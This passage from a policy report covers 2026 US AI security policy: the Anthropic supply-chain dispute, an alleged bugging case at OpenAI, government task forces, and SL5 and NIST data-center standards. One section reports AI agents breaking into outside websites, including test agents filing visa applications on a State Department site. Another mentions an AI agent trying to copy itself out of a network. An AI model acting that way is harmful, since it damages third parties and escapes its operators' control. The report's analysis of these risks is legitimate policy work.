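Advice improved the most. Previously, the company could read public guidance from the NSA's AI Security Center or ask CISA and the FBI for help. Now the NSA and the Energy Department must seek out companies willing to work with them. They might recommend requiring a colleague's approval before anyone copies model weights, one of RAND's SL3 measures. That would make the theft harder even if nobody had noticed the recruiter. The easiest way to stop the theft, though, would be for the engineer to report the contact herself.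 She may say nothing if she fears losing her job or visa, and neither directive assures her that she would keep them.

### Section 3(b) and the dispute with Anthropic

Section 3(b) of the memorandum gives companies a reason to hesitate over these partnerships. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Under one of those policies, no company may be able to prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, or disable or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, and must report them to the White House.

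Section 3(b) covers contracts, not security partnerships. A company that had lost its contracts could still be "willing" under section 4(c), and the memorandum does not bar agencies from helping it. However, agencies might not keep the two relationships separate, and the main evidence for this concern is the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic.

The dispute began in late 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel its services. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said that no company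 doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have applied to cloud companies that run Claude in their data centers.

The break with Anthropic disrupted security work unrelated to the disputed terms. The National Nuclear Security Administration paused projects that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders, according to the court's order. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the agency had teamed up with the company on a tool in August 2025. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools. In March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

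The two courts reached different outcomes. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also held that the designation violated the law it relied on, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the department didn't need to show hostile intent. It also found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law required malicious intent too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department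 Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The evidence in the Washington case gives companies reason to be wary of security partnerships. Steptoe reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and on Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would breach its terms. According to Lin's order, which appears to describe the same incidents, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The complaint about the operation came from an unnamed executive's comment to a software vendor, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company had no objection. Routine supplier problems had become arguments for excluding Anthropic. A lawyer at another developer might well ask how the department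 could use a list of weaknesses in their own company's network.

Several trade associations supported Anthropic in the case through TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

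The administration replies that a commander can't rely on a tool whose maker might forbid its use in the middle of an operation. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, presents the policy as protection for soldiers and says Biden's approach had left them dependent on single vendors. It describes the security partnerships as an offer to willing companies. It also cites the Department of War's May 2026 agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, which suggests that the Anthropic dispute had not deterred the industry. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the department after Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued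 that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

This argument is persuasive about buying AI, and Lin herself wrote that the department is free to choose its suppliers. It is less persuasive as a defense of the wider penalties, particularly since the government kept seeking Anthropic's help. In April 2026 the company and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a model good at finding software flaws, and Lin cited news reports that the NSA had begun using it. This is the best evidence that security cooperation can survive a contract dispute. But in that case the government wanted something from Anthropic, while section 4(c) asks the agencies to help a company.

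*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, which takes no institutional position, presents differing assessments by two former officials. Both think the memorandum can't be read apart from the Anthropic dispute. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees contracts and security partnerships as incentives that give the government leverage over companies whose technology it can't build itself, with contract termination as the penalty. He thinks the memorandum leaves open who decides the limits of military AI use, and he wants Congress to settle that. Michael Horowitz, a former Defense Department official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admitted. He thinks the main problem is credibility, because people doubt that this administration will follow its own language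 on accountability. He also asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. Nguyen's account makes the partnerships sound less like free help than section 4(c) does, and that may put off a company that wants protection without having the government as a customer.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected to different parts of the memorandum. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticized the loss of a Biden-era framework that had banned some uses of AI and required safeguards for others. It also objected that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. EPIC did not discuss the security partnerships, but its second objection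 is relevant to them because many of the people whom agencies might help to vet are noncitizens, who have reason to want the same protections in writing.

The dispute was still unresolved in late November. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree. On November 20, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which is broader than the two restrictions in Lin's order.

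Lost trust probably matters more for some of the six forms of help than for others. A developer that distrusts the Department of War risks little by accepting a list of hostile internet addresses from the NSA, which is part of that department. It risks much more by letting government testers into its network or giving the government staff records for vetting. The Energy Department or the FBI might be easier partners for that work, but section 4(c) does not name the FBI, and the Energy Department's nuclear agency had sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

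## What followed for AI companies, June to December 2026

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 gave four officials until October 3, 2026, to develop partnerships that would help AI companies secure their technology. It is unclear whether they met that deadline. In late August the Wilson Center mentioned the partnerships only as something the memorandum had directed, and the officials quoted in October about spying at AI companies mentioned none. Agencies could have reached agreements without announcing them, since section 4(c) did not require an announcement. The government's public work in these months dealt mostly with the harm that AI models might cause, and most of the publicly known defenses against spies came from the companies themselves.

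### Early access and the NSA

Executive Order 14409 set an August 1 deadline for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine new models before release. A testing program existed by the end of August, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported on August 27 that the NSA was taking a key role in it. The agency's deputy director said the NSA wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were participating.

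The deputy director was describing a goal, since the order covers only some models and lets developers decline. Developers may still find it hard to refuse, because the NSA belongs to the Department of War, which buys AI from several of the leading companies. The administration also showed in June that it could restrict a model without any framework. According to the Wilson Center, the administration placed a temporary export control on Anthropic's Mythos/Fable system, limiting access for non-US persons, after Anthropic's partners reported ways around the safeguards. A company that shows its model to officials early is more likely to hear such objections before customers depend on the model.

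The program could help companies prevent theft, but it also creates a risk. Testing puts NSA staff in regular contact with developers' engineers, and the NSA's director must carry out section 4(c) through the agency's AI Security Center. An analyst arranging access to an unreleased model may notice that too many people can reach it, and tell the company. But as more developers join, a foreign service would gain more by breaking into the government's testing systems, particularly if the NSA holds copies of the weights. The NSA may be right not to name participants, because a list would help a spy choose targets, but without one outsiders can't judge whether most of the leading developers have joined or only a few.

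A month earlier, Whitford and Dress (2026) had argued in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had "veered" from the plan and was fueling market uncertainty. The choice of agencies supports their claim that the approach had departed from the plan. The plan assigned CAISI to evaluate American models for national security risks, while the order let the NSA decide which models the framework covers. The NSA knows far more than CAISI about how foreign services operate, but it is less free to explain its decisions to the companies they affect.

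### The Wilson Center's audit of the Action Plan

On August 27, the Wilson Center assessed all 103 recommendations in the Action Plan. Using public evidence, it counted seven as completed, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and it could not verify the other 33. Most of the evidence was guidance, requests for information, solicitations, task forces and procurement programs, so "completed" meant that an agency had produced something official and public, whether or not it had changed anything outside government. For example, the Wilson Center thought the Commerce Department had moved furthest among agencies working on the plan's international pillar because its export program had received 78 applications, though the department had not yet publicly named a priority package.

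The audit's text does not discuss the action on protecting AI companies from hackers and insiders, or give its status. An auditor could defend rating it "partly implemented", because NIST had described CAISI's testing of OpenAI and Anthropic products as part of the task. But those tests did not include an attempt to steal a model from its owner, so "not publicly verifiable" seems more accurate on the narrower question of espionage.

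That rating would not show that agencies had done nothing. The Wilson Center observed that the record is strongest where a department can satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and weaker where success depends on agreement with companies. Protecting a developer requires the company's agreement and produces few documents suitable for publication, because a report on the company's weak points would help a thief. The Wilson Center suggested that Congress require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations. For the recommendation on protecting AI companies, agencies could safely report how many companies they had helped and how many warnings they had sent, without naming the companies or describing their networks.

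### The White House Accord

Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House on September 29. They signed a voluntary agreement that MeriTalk (2026) calls the White House Accord on Superintelligence Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities. "SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI. Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described its principles as "morally binding", so a company that ignored them would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

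In remarks reported by MeriTalk, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, discussed the accord as a promise by developers to take responsibility for what their products do. Neither he nor House Speaker Mike Johnson connected it with theft or insiders. The accord could still help with theft if a company's internal controls include its security. An auditor might check whether an engineer can copy model weights without a colleague's approval, and report to directors who would otherwise hear only from the company's own security team. But whether an auditor checks this depends on the company's instructions, and the company has a reason to keep the details of its defenses from outsiders.

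On the same day, Trump also signed an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The Justice Department later relied on the order when it reorganized its work on AI.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, the day after the section 4(c) deadline, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Clayton in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to MeriTalk, it has 120 days to submit recommendations, so they would be due February 1, 2027, if the count began on October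 4.

The announcement partly answered a complaint about the Action Plan, that several agencies shared responsibility for protecting AI companies and none was in charge. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the task force will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI firms, critical infrastructure organizations and civil society groups. Clayton is also one of the four officials responsible for the partnerships under section 4(c), so he could decide which agency a worried company should call. He had little time to do so before October 3, because his Senate confirmation hearing was not until July 15.

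The force's membership may discourage companies from asking it for help. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman sits on the force, has taken legal action against companies whose poor security exposed customers' data, so a developer that has just found an intruder may hesitate to tell the force. Michael's department had excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a position he would repeat in November. The force can still help developers, but a company's lawyers would want to know who would see its report.

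Geller found no sign that CISA was involved in the project. Its absence matters to AI companies as well as infrastructure operators, because CISA has no spying or military role and a developer with foreign customers could work with it more easily than with the NSA. CISA had also spent months designing the planned information-sharing center for AI.

The force first met on October 15. Afterwards Clayton described its workstreams on CNBC, according to Asianet Newsable. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, led by David Sacks, would study AI's risks with experts including Nobel laureates. Separate committees would work on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability. No committee was dedicated to theft from AI companies, though the law enforcement committee could take it up. Clayton said commercial and state-sponsored espionage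 were both "realities" that companies and the government had to guard against. He cited the recording device found at OpenAI as an example of how far people would go to overtake the United States, but did not say a state was behind it.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was concealed in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it around September 28. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with government. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) reports that executives also used the room to brief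 officials.

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and US permanent resident, on October 9. He had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, after five years at Meta. The complaint, unsealed on October 13, charged him only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, according to IANS's *OpenAI engineer held in US over secret recorder*. Prosecutors did not charge him with stealing trade secrets, economic espionage, or acting as a foreign government's agent. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

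The evidence in the complaint is mostly circumstantial. Prosecutors say Alfozan asked a workplace software tool about OpenAI's meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and where its leaders met outside partners. Between September 24 and 30, someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask about building, hiding and remotely operating an audio recorder, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Investigators say this account shared several identifiers with his own. Security cameras recorded him near the conference room nearly a dozen times in September, though he was not authorized to use the room, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

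The room had no camera when the device was planted. OpenAI then installed one, and prosecutors say it showed Alfozan entering the room on October 5 and looking behind the television. That day he also allegedly left a bag unattended elsewhere in the building, and security staff found his wallet, identification and another similar recorder inside. If prosecutors prove these claims, they are strong evidence that he knew about the device. They do not show what he wanted the recordings for, and prosecutors do not give a purpose in the complaint.

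Prosecutors raised Alfozan's connections with Saudi Arabia in court. When he was arrested, he, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets there for October 12. Prosecutors also said his phone showed frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for an AI initiative in the country, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. On October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused to release him. Tse was particularly concerned that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the whole bond, because Alfozan would then lose nothing by fleeing.

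His lawyers had an innocent explanation for much of this. They said his wife had to leave the United States because her work authorization had ended, and that he was about to start parental leave. He had traveled to Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years and had always come back. He had also talked on a podcast about wanting to return there eventually, which a recruited spy would have had good reason to avoid. William Pernik, one of his lawyers, asked people not to draw conclusions from his nationality.

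In November, prosecutors who had called Alfozan a danger to national security in October said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. A week later, on November 24, prosecutor Nick Parker told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings. He also said there was trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports these statements from the New York Times. The statements are compatible, because an engineer works with confidential material every day and can have it without having stolen it. To bring a theft charge, prosecutors will have to explain how he got the material and what he meant to do with it.

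At that hearing, Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send Alfozan back to jail because of his communications with Saudi officials, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The court was due to hear that request on December 3. His trial is set for January 20, 2027, although the defense plans to seek a delay.

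Officials in Washington described the case in stronger terms than the charge did. Attorney General Todd Blanche called it an alleged attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications, and said the theft of advanced AI was a serious threat to national security. Clayton and FBI Director Kash Patel also described the arrest as protecting American technology. IANS reports that the Justice Department linked the prosecution to a presidential memorandum on protecting AI advances, without identifying which one. If it was NSPM-11, this was one of the few times officials publicly used the memorandum to justify action against a suspected insider. But the arrest did not require a section 4(c) partnership, and that section does not name the FBI, which made the arrest.

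The charge of intercepting conversations has an advantage for prosecutors because it does not depend on who would have received them. The government can win by proving that Alfozan used the device, without identifying a foreign beneficiary. In the Google case, Linwei Ding's economic espionage convictions failed over the question of whom he meant to benefit.

The case also shows the limits of security designed around model weights. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. But anyone who recorded its executives could have learned which research directions looked promising and which products were coming, a kind of leak that RAND's participants had worried about. The device was an ordinary microcontroller with a microphone, a model that sold on Amazon for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times. Encrypting the weights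 or limiting who can copy them would not have stopped such a device, but regular searches of meeting rooms might have. Government specialists do these searches in their own buildings, and helping companies do the same would fit the technical support that section 4(c) allows.

OpenAI found the device within about two days of its suspected installation and says it used its own models to work out where it had come from and who had planted it. The FBI made the arrest nine days after the discovery. Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads. OpenAI's speed is encouraging, but the problem started before the device found in September if the recordings Parker described came from earlier devices or meetings. Parker did not say in the reported remarks when the recordings began.

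### The Justice Department's task force

On October 13, the day the court unsealed the OpenAI complaint, Blanche signed a memorandum creating a Super Intelligence Task Force inside the Justice Department. The department announced the task force on November 5. Two of his deputies, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead it, and its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. According to ExecutiveGov, the task force absorbed the staff and open cases of an AI task force created in January, whose only job, according to the Wilson Center, was to challenge state AI laws.

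The new task force is meant to coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases on AI and keep investigations from interfering with each other. For example, FBI agents in San Francisco might be watching a recruiter who has approached an engineer at one developer while prosecutors in Seattle examine missing files at another. If both offices notify the task force, someone there can notice that the same recruiter is involved in both cases. The memorandum says offices should notify the task force when they open an investigation and again before they bring charges, but only when it asks. Prosecutors can skip notification in an emergency, such as when evidence might disappear.

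It is less certain that the task force will concentrate on theft. The memorandum quotes a presidential mandate that American leadership in AI "be safeguarded against compromise", which could include theft. But The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes its more specific aim as preventing "the misuse of SI" by foreign states, criminal organizations and people engaged in fraud. Blanche's statement, in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), was about keeping the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors". Using a chatbot to write fraudulent emails is misuse of AI, but someone who steals a company's training methods may never use a model at all.

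Weiss said the department also intended to strengthen routine reporting on AI's risks and to press companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave. These aims have more to do with regulation than with counterintelligence. The task force can still pursue spies, and Patel called protecting American AI innovation one of the FBI's "highest counterintelligence priorities" in his statement on the OpenAI arrest. So far, the task force has contributed to company security mainly by giving the FBI and prosecutors a common place to discuss AI cases.

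### What companies did themselves

While the government was setting up these bodies, the largest developers were hiring its former employees. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation published on November 24. The investigation reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. Some of these details came from a person familiar with each company's plans, so they are less certain than the measures the companies have confirmed.

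Former intelligence officers know how foreign services find and recruit people. They can recognize a consulting job that pays too much for too little work, or an applicant whose history looks invented. They also know whom to call at the FBI. But they no longer have access to their agencies' current intelligence, and a former CIA officer ordinarily needs a new clearance arrangement to receive classified warnings for a private company. Companies could get that intelligence through government partnerships, but not through hiring alone.

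Some of this work began before the June 2026 directives. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security. Its board already included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025 whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and former senator Roy Blunt. These appointments also help the companies sell to the government and understand what it wants, so the companies probably made them only partly to protect against spies.

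The companies also changed their buildings. OpenAI separates private meeting rooms from public ones and restricts access to parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", as the Financial Times calls them. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers would let fewer people reach a sensitive conversation or computer. They can't do much about people who already have approval, and they make it harder for researchers in different teams to help one another.

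Anthropic told the Financial Times that it used strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. It disclosed more in its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission before its shares were listed in November, writing that it had been, and expected to continue to be, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors might put pressure on employees after they joined. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, because investors can sue over omissions. But Anthropic reported the false-identity attempts as something that had already happened, and misleading investors about that would carry legal consequences.

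A company can screen for fake applicants before giving them access to anything valuable, by asking for identity documents, meeting them in person and checking with previous employers. The government can help with relatively little intrusion, for example by describing the false papers and work histories that a foreign service has used elsewhere. Recognizing an honest employee who is later pressured or recruited requires watching people for years, which is expensive for the company, unpleasant for its staff, and may drive away the researchers whose loyalty the company wants to keep.

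### From theft to what models do

In several incidents during the summer of 2026, AI systems acting on their own compromised other organizations' websites, and the government was among those affected. This gave officials a more immediate concern than stolen secrets. In one case, Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to a New York Times report that MeriTalk cites. Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations repair their systems.

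On October 17, he said the public wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". He said a central priority for the Super Intelligence Force was to establish how companies report incidents and how the government responds, and that it was considering making reports mandatory. He also said developers were responsible when their products broke into websites. This was a marked change from the voluntary cooperation of the Action Plan, but it applied to what models do to other people. No official proposed a comparable duty to report the theft of a model.

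That is a substantial shift in the White House's attention, though theft remained on the agenda. When the court unsealed the OpenAI complaint, the attorney general, the intelligence director and the head of the FBI all issued statements. But they were responding to a crime that a company had already discovered. The known new preventive bodies and commitments mostly concern the behavior of AI systems. This may be partly because companies complain to the government when an AI agent breaks into their computers, while a developer that loses a secret has reasons to stay quiet.

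Clayton's aims of holding a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies and policing them could also conflict, because companies will be less candid with officials who can punish them. The 2015 law on sharing threat information was due to expire on December 11, and even if Congress extends it, it would not protect a company from the consequences of harm its own agents had caused.

The problems overlap, and a sensible reporting rule could cover both. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the owner's safeguards, so the theft may lead to the kinds of attack that officials now fear. A rule that required developers to report only what their own systems had done would miss the theft until the stolen copy caused damage. Limiting how much data can leave a network and requiring human approval before sensitive files move hinder an engineer stealing weights as well as an AI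 agent trying to copy itself elsewhere. Companies that strengthen these controls because of the summer's incidents may therefore become harder to steal from, even if officials never ask them to protect themselves from spies.

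## High-security computing for government AI, July 2025 to December 2026

The Action Plan called for data centers that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies to resist attacks by the most capable states, roughly RAND's SL5. It recommended new technical standards for these centers and wider use of classified computing. A year later NIST had published a draft on threats to the computers inside such centers, and a nonprofit group had published a design that also covered the building, the staff and the chips.

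### What would stop a major state

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, started in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists decision-makers from AI laboratories, chip suppliers, data-center operators and national security leaders among the group's participants. A preliminary draft of the group's standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026. It turns RAND's description of SL5 into specific controls that extend NIST's existing catalogue for federal systems, starting with those that take years to prepare.

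The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion and access that a state has built over decades. Such an attacker can target the network, staff, suppliers and building at the same time.

The building follows Intelligence Community Directive 705, the construction rules for rooms where agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. Staff enter through a vestibule that stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Some equipment needs shielding because running computers give off faint radio signals and electrical fluctuations that may let a nearby listener recover data. A company protecting only weights and encryption keys could adopt fewer of the rules than one also protecting research ideas. In a government building, an official certifies compliance, but Thiergart and colleagues give that job to the company's own chief security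 officer or site manager, who may be under pressure to open on time.

The draft sorts staff into five levels by what they can access. The company runs basic checks at the lowest level and interviews employees and their references at the top two levels. Only people at the highest level can enter the protected areas without an escort, and they must work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest a private company can come to government clearances, but they don't know whether it is close enough. This is less of a problem for a government agency, which can require real clearances.

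In an ordinary server, an intruder who controls the machine may be able to read the weights while the AI chip uses them. Under the draft, each chip holds its own keys, receives encrypted data, decrypts it only internally, encrypts the results before they leave, and runs only programs with an approved digital signature. Chips on sale in early 2026 did not do all of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depended on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and commercial designs did not account for physical attacks.

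Signatures alone don't stop a careful thief, because two approved programs might leak the model together. One might copy weights into a results file, and the other might send results files out. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC has the chip check the sequence of tasks. Alternatively, a company could allow only fixed programs that it has tested in combination, which needs no help from the chip maker but may be harder to build. Changes to chips take years, so buyers have to ask for them while the maker is still designing the chip.

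The center's network has no outside connection. It can span several buildings over links encrypted by two devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. Every system with direct access to the weights is in a "weight enclave" inside the network. Each enclave must fit in one building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it.

This limit matters because it slows theft. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the enclave could send out only one megabit per second (a figure chosen for illustration), the copy would take about 185 days and use the whole connection. A thief who used only a tenth of the connection to stay hidden would need about five years, and the model would be obsolete by then.

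A limit of one megabit per second still allows roughly 31,000 tokens of text per second, enough for about 600 researchers to receive answers at 50 tokens per second each, but far too little for a public service with millions of customers. A training method could leak at that rate in a fraction of a second, so the limit protects model weights but does almost nothing to stop ideas from leaking.

Attackers may also have poisoned incoming data. Under the draft, all outside data stays in a separate area until software and people have checked it. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably detect data poisoned by a skilled attacker.

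### The cost in speed and money

Working on an isolated network slows almost everything an AI engineer does. Programmers can't look up answers on the web or install libraries directly from the internet. Code must be tested and signed before it runs in an enclave that holds model weights. Vetting delays new hires and rules some out.

Training across several sites is affected most. When two buildings train one model together, they repeatedly exchange gradients, the adjustments that each has calculated for the weights. Without compression, one set of gradients can be as large as the model, so it would take the same 185 days to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. They also speculate that training could exchange gradients once a day instead of constantly. Companies are instead linking sites more closely, because one site often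 can't supply enough power. Microsoft, for instance, connects data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so that they can train models together.

A company can foresee some of the costs, such as shielding, guards, duplicate network equipment and background investigations, but idle chips may cost more. If a company spends $10 billion on a cluster that it will replace after five years, each day of the cluster's life costs about $5.5 million, and procedures that waste a tenth of its capacity cost $200 million a year. The cost of downtime also discourages a company from investigating an intrusion thoroughly, since a week's shutdown would waste about $38 million.

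### NIST's draft on AI data centers

The Wilson Center's August 2026 audit cites only one publication on data-center security, the NIST draft. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which were to share the work on standards, may have written classified ones for classified sites.

Data centers that train advanced AI models needed new security standards. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026) compared widely used standards with the needs of these centers. Ordinary data centers concentrate on inspecting traffic that enters and leaves, but in a training cluster huge volumes of data move between the chips, often with no point at which to inspect them. The foundation also found that the standards include too little about checkpoints, the copies that a long training run saves so that it can restart after a failure. Each checkpoint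 is a portable copy of the model, so a thief can steal it from backup storage without reaching the chips.

NIST published its draft, SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, on July 27, 2026. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) cite the Action Plan's call for standards as one reason for writing it. Yang Guo works in NIST's computer security division and Bennett Tomlinson at CAISI, both of which the plan had named.

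The new draft started from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers, which resemble AI data centers in many ways. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) had adapted NIST's general controls to those machines. Its co-authors came from the Defense Department's supercomputing program and the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, among other places, so the new draft drew indirectly on the experience of the military and the laboratories.

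Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing environment into computing, storage, access and management zones. AI centers are more exposed than supercomputers mainly in the access zone. A supercomputer serves a limited group of scientists, while an AI center may answer requests from the public through a gateway and exchange data with outside systems.

They then describe threats and challenges under 14 headings. Several concern theft, including theft by insiders, theft through distillation, and customers who share a machine and find ways to read one another's data. Others concern reliability, such as chips that silently produce wrong results. The part on firmware, the software built into hardware, may be the most useful for defenders. Most servers contain a small controller that lets administrators restart and repair them remotely. An attacker who takes it over can change how the server starts and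 plant code that survives a complete wipe of its disks. The Foundation for American Innovation had reached a similar conclusion and recommended giving the network that connects these controllers the strictest protection.

The recommendations fall into six groups:

- strengthen the gateway, and log users' queries and the model's answers;
- monitor who uses data and models, and how;
- check every user, device and program continuously, and use chips that can verify software and process data in protected areas;
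- require a person's approval for critical actions;
- design training runs so that they survive hardware failures;
- build in security and verification from the start.

These recommendations are sensible, but most well-run companies would already agree with them, and the paper itself calls them basic. Its example of human approval concerns a company that releases the wrong model by accident, whereas RAND's SL3 requires more than one person to approve especially sensitive actions. The paper treats checkpoints mainly as a way to recover from failures and does not discuss the risk that someone could steal them.

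The differences from the task force's design are mostly differences of scope.

| | Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | About 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion | State and other attackers, with no defined level |
| Building | Intelligence-agency construction rules and shielding | Left to a separate effort |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting, with pairs in sensitive areas | Describes insider threats, but leaves staffing to a separate effort |
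| Chips | Specific protections, some not yet on the market | General advice to use available protections |
| Outside connections | None | Monitored gateways |
| Data leaving | Hardware limit on each weight enclave | Mentions that high-security centers can limit transfer rates |

The law firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) presented the draft as implementing the Action Plan's call for high-security standards. That reading is generous, because Guo and Tomlinson describe their work as groundwork for future guidelines on the computing environment, which would form one part of a framework for the whole center. The draft doesn't set a security level to meet, so an agency couldn't use it to decide whether a building would withstand a major state.

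Public comments closed on September 25. For supercomputers, NIST published its threat analysis in 2024, and Guo and colleagues published the final controls in May 2026. At that pace, final controls for AI computing could arrive around 2028 or 2029, after agencies and companies have built many of the centers that need them.

### Classified clouds and federal land

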